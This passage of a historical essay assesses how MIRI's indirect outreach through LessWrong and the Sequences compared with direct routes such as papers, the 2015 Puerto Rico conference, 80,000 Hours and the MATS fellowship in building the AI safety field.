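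The indirect strategy deserves some credit for the increase, because Muehlhauser, who led it, had come to the Institute through LessWrong. But the strategy played no part in some of the most influential early publications. Yudkowsky drafted his chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks* before he began blogging, and in 2008 Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist associated with the Institute, published a paper on why AI systems with different goals might all seek resources. The next edition of the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, included three and a half pages on AI risk and Friendly AI and discussed both men's work. Thousands of computer science students use that book. Russell later founded a research centre at Berkeley, in 2016, that trains doctoral students to work on AI safety.

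A few inexpensive papers therefore reached the kind of person Karnofsky thought the Institute was missing, but they may not have persuaded Russell of much. Russell and Norvig had already asked what would happen if AI succeeded in the 1995 first edition of their textbook, and Russell became an active campaigner only after 2013.

Other leading researchers were less receptive. In 2008 and 2009 the main American association for AI research convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. Its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, although they wanted more research on keeping complex systems under control. This was about the best hearing the direct route could have received at the time, and it did not lead to a new field. More papers from the Institute might have helped a little, but researchers who thought human-level AI was a century away would still have given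 priority to other work.

Muehlhauser proposed approaching such people personally in *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, part of a 2012 series. He suggested introductory papers and conversations with scientists whose work mattered most to general AI, including Shane Legg. The Institute was also studying people who had changed course because they feared the consequences of their work, such as the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project. One commenter suggested concentrating on the few researchers who already sympathised, since they could advise the Institute on how to persuade the rest.

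A hostile commenter there thought the Institute would do harm, because experts would come to associate concern about AI with cranks. His example was the argument in the Sequences that many-worlds is the simplest interpretation of quantum mechanics, where simplicity means roughly the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the observations. He objected that such a program must also specify which world the observer is in, and that the extra code might cancel the advantage. Another commenter agreed that many-worlds did not help much by this measure, but a third thought the question too subtle to condemn a whole organisation for. Specialists who noticed such a dispute might well have trusted the Institute less on AI, in which case the essays made direct recruitment harder, but nobody has measured how often this happened.

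Bostrom did not need the indirect strategy to write *Superintelligence*. He had published on the subject in 1998 and directed his own institute at Oxford since 2005, backed by the university's money and reputation. Muehlhauser expected the book to take him more than two years. Bostrom learned a good deal from Yudkowsky, but much of what he used was in print by 2008. He could probably have finished a similar book by 2009 if he had made it his priority. That book would have come out three years before neural networks began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins, and it would probably have reached a much smaller audience.

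### Direct routes that needed a field

The conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 would have been much harder to hold earlier. There, the Future of Life Institute brought prominent AI researchers from universities and companies together with people who worried about the long-term danger, and Musk's pledge and the institute's grants followed. The Singularity Institute had been holding its Summit since 2006, and attendance had reached about 1,000 by 2011. But most attendees were enthusiasts for future technology, and the Summit did not lead to a grant programme for researchers.

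By 2015 the organisers had advantages that money alone could not have bought nine years earlier. Neural networks were improving quickly, Google had bought DeepMind, and many of the guests knew Bostrom's book. The organisers also relied on people whom the indirect strategy had helped bring in, including CFAR alumni and Tallinn, whom MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists among its major donors. The Puerto Rico conference was therefore a success for the direct route, and the indirect route contributed to it.

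Career advice also depended on earlier work. 80,000 Hours started in 2011, and Open Philanthropy's surveys suggest that it later influenced more people in this field than Yudkowsky's writing did. Its founders came from the philosophy of charitable giving at Oxford and did not need LessWrong for their basic idea. But Shulman, who was connected with MIRI, contributed research and career counselling to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which then housed 80,000 Hours. An adviser in 2006 would also have had almost nowhere to send people, since even the Singularity Institute had only a few paid posts.

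The research fellowship MATS has the most impressive output of the direct routes. More than 400 people went through it between late 2021, when it began, and the end of 2025. By its own count, fellows had helped write more than 150 papers, and about four fifths of the fellows who finished before 2025 were working in AI safety. CFAR never published comparable figures. However, most fellows had decided to work on AI safety before they applied, so MATS deserves more credit for making them into researchers than for recruiting them, and some would have become researchers without it.

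A fellowship of this size needs mentors, and in 2006 perhaps two or three people in the world could have supervised a project on Friendly AI. MATS's first mentor was Evan Hubinger, who had begun his best-known work at MIRI's summer programme, and MATS initially used offices run by the team behind LessWrong. The indirect strategy had therefore helped supply mentors for what may be the best direct route. Other mentors came from ordinary machine learning, and their share has grown with the field.

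Yudkowsky had already tried apprenticeship on a tiny scale, though. In an August 2007 essay, he mentioned Marcello Herreshoff, a student who had competed nationally in mathematics and computing and had worked with him on AI theory for a year. Herreshoff was one of the four people at the November 2012 workshop. Holding four such workshops a year from 2007 to 2012 would have cost about $120,000, almost exactly what the two employees stole, and would have taken Yudkowsky away from his essays for perhaps a month or two each year.

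The Institute could have afforded that without giving up the Sequences, but finding people to invite would have been harder. Paul Christiano, who was also at the 2012 workshop, was still at school in 2006. By the time he was ready for research, LessWrong had a community where he could discuss these problems.
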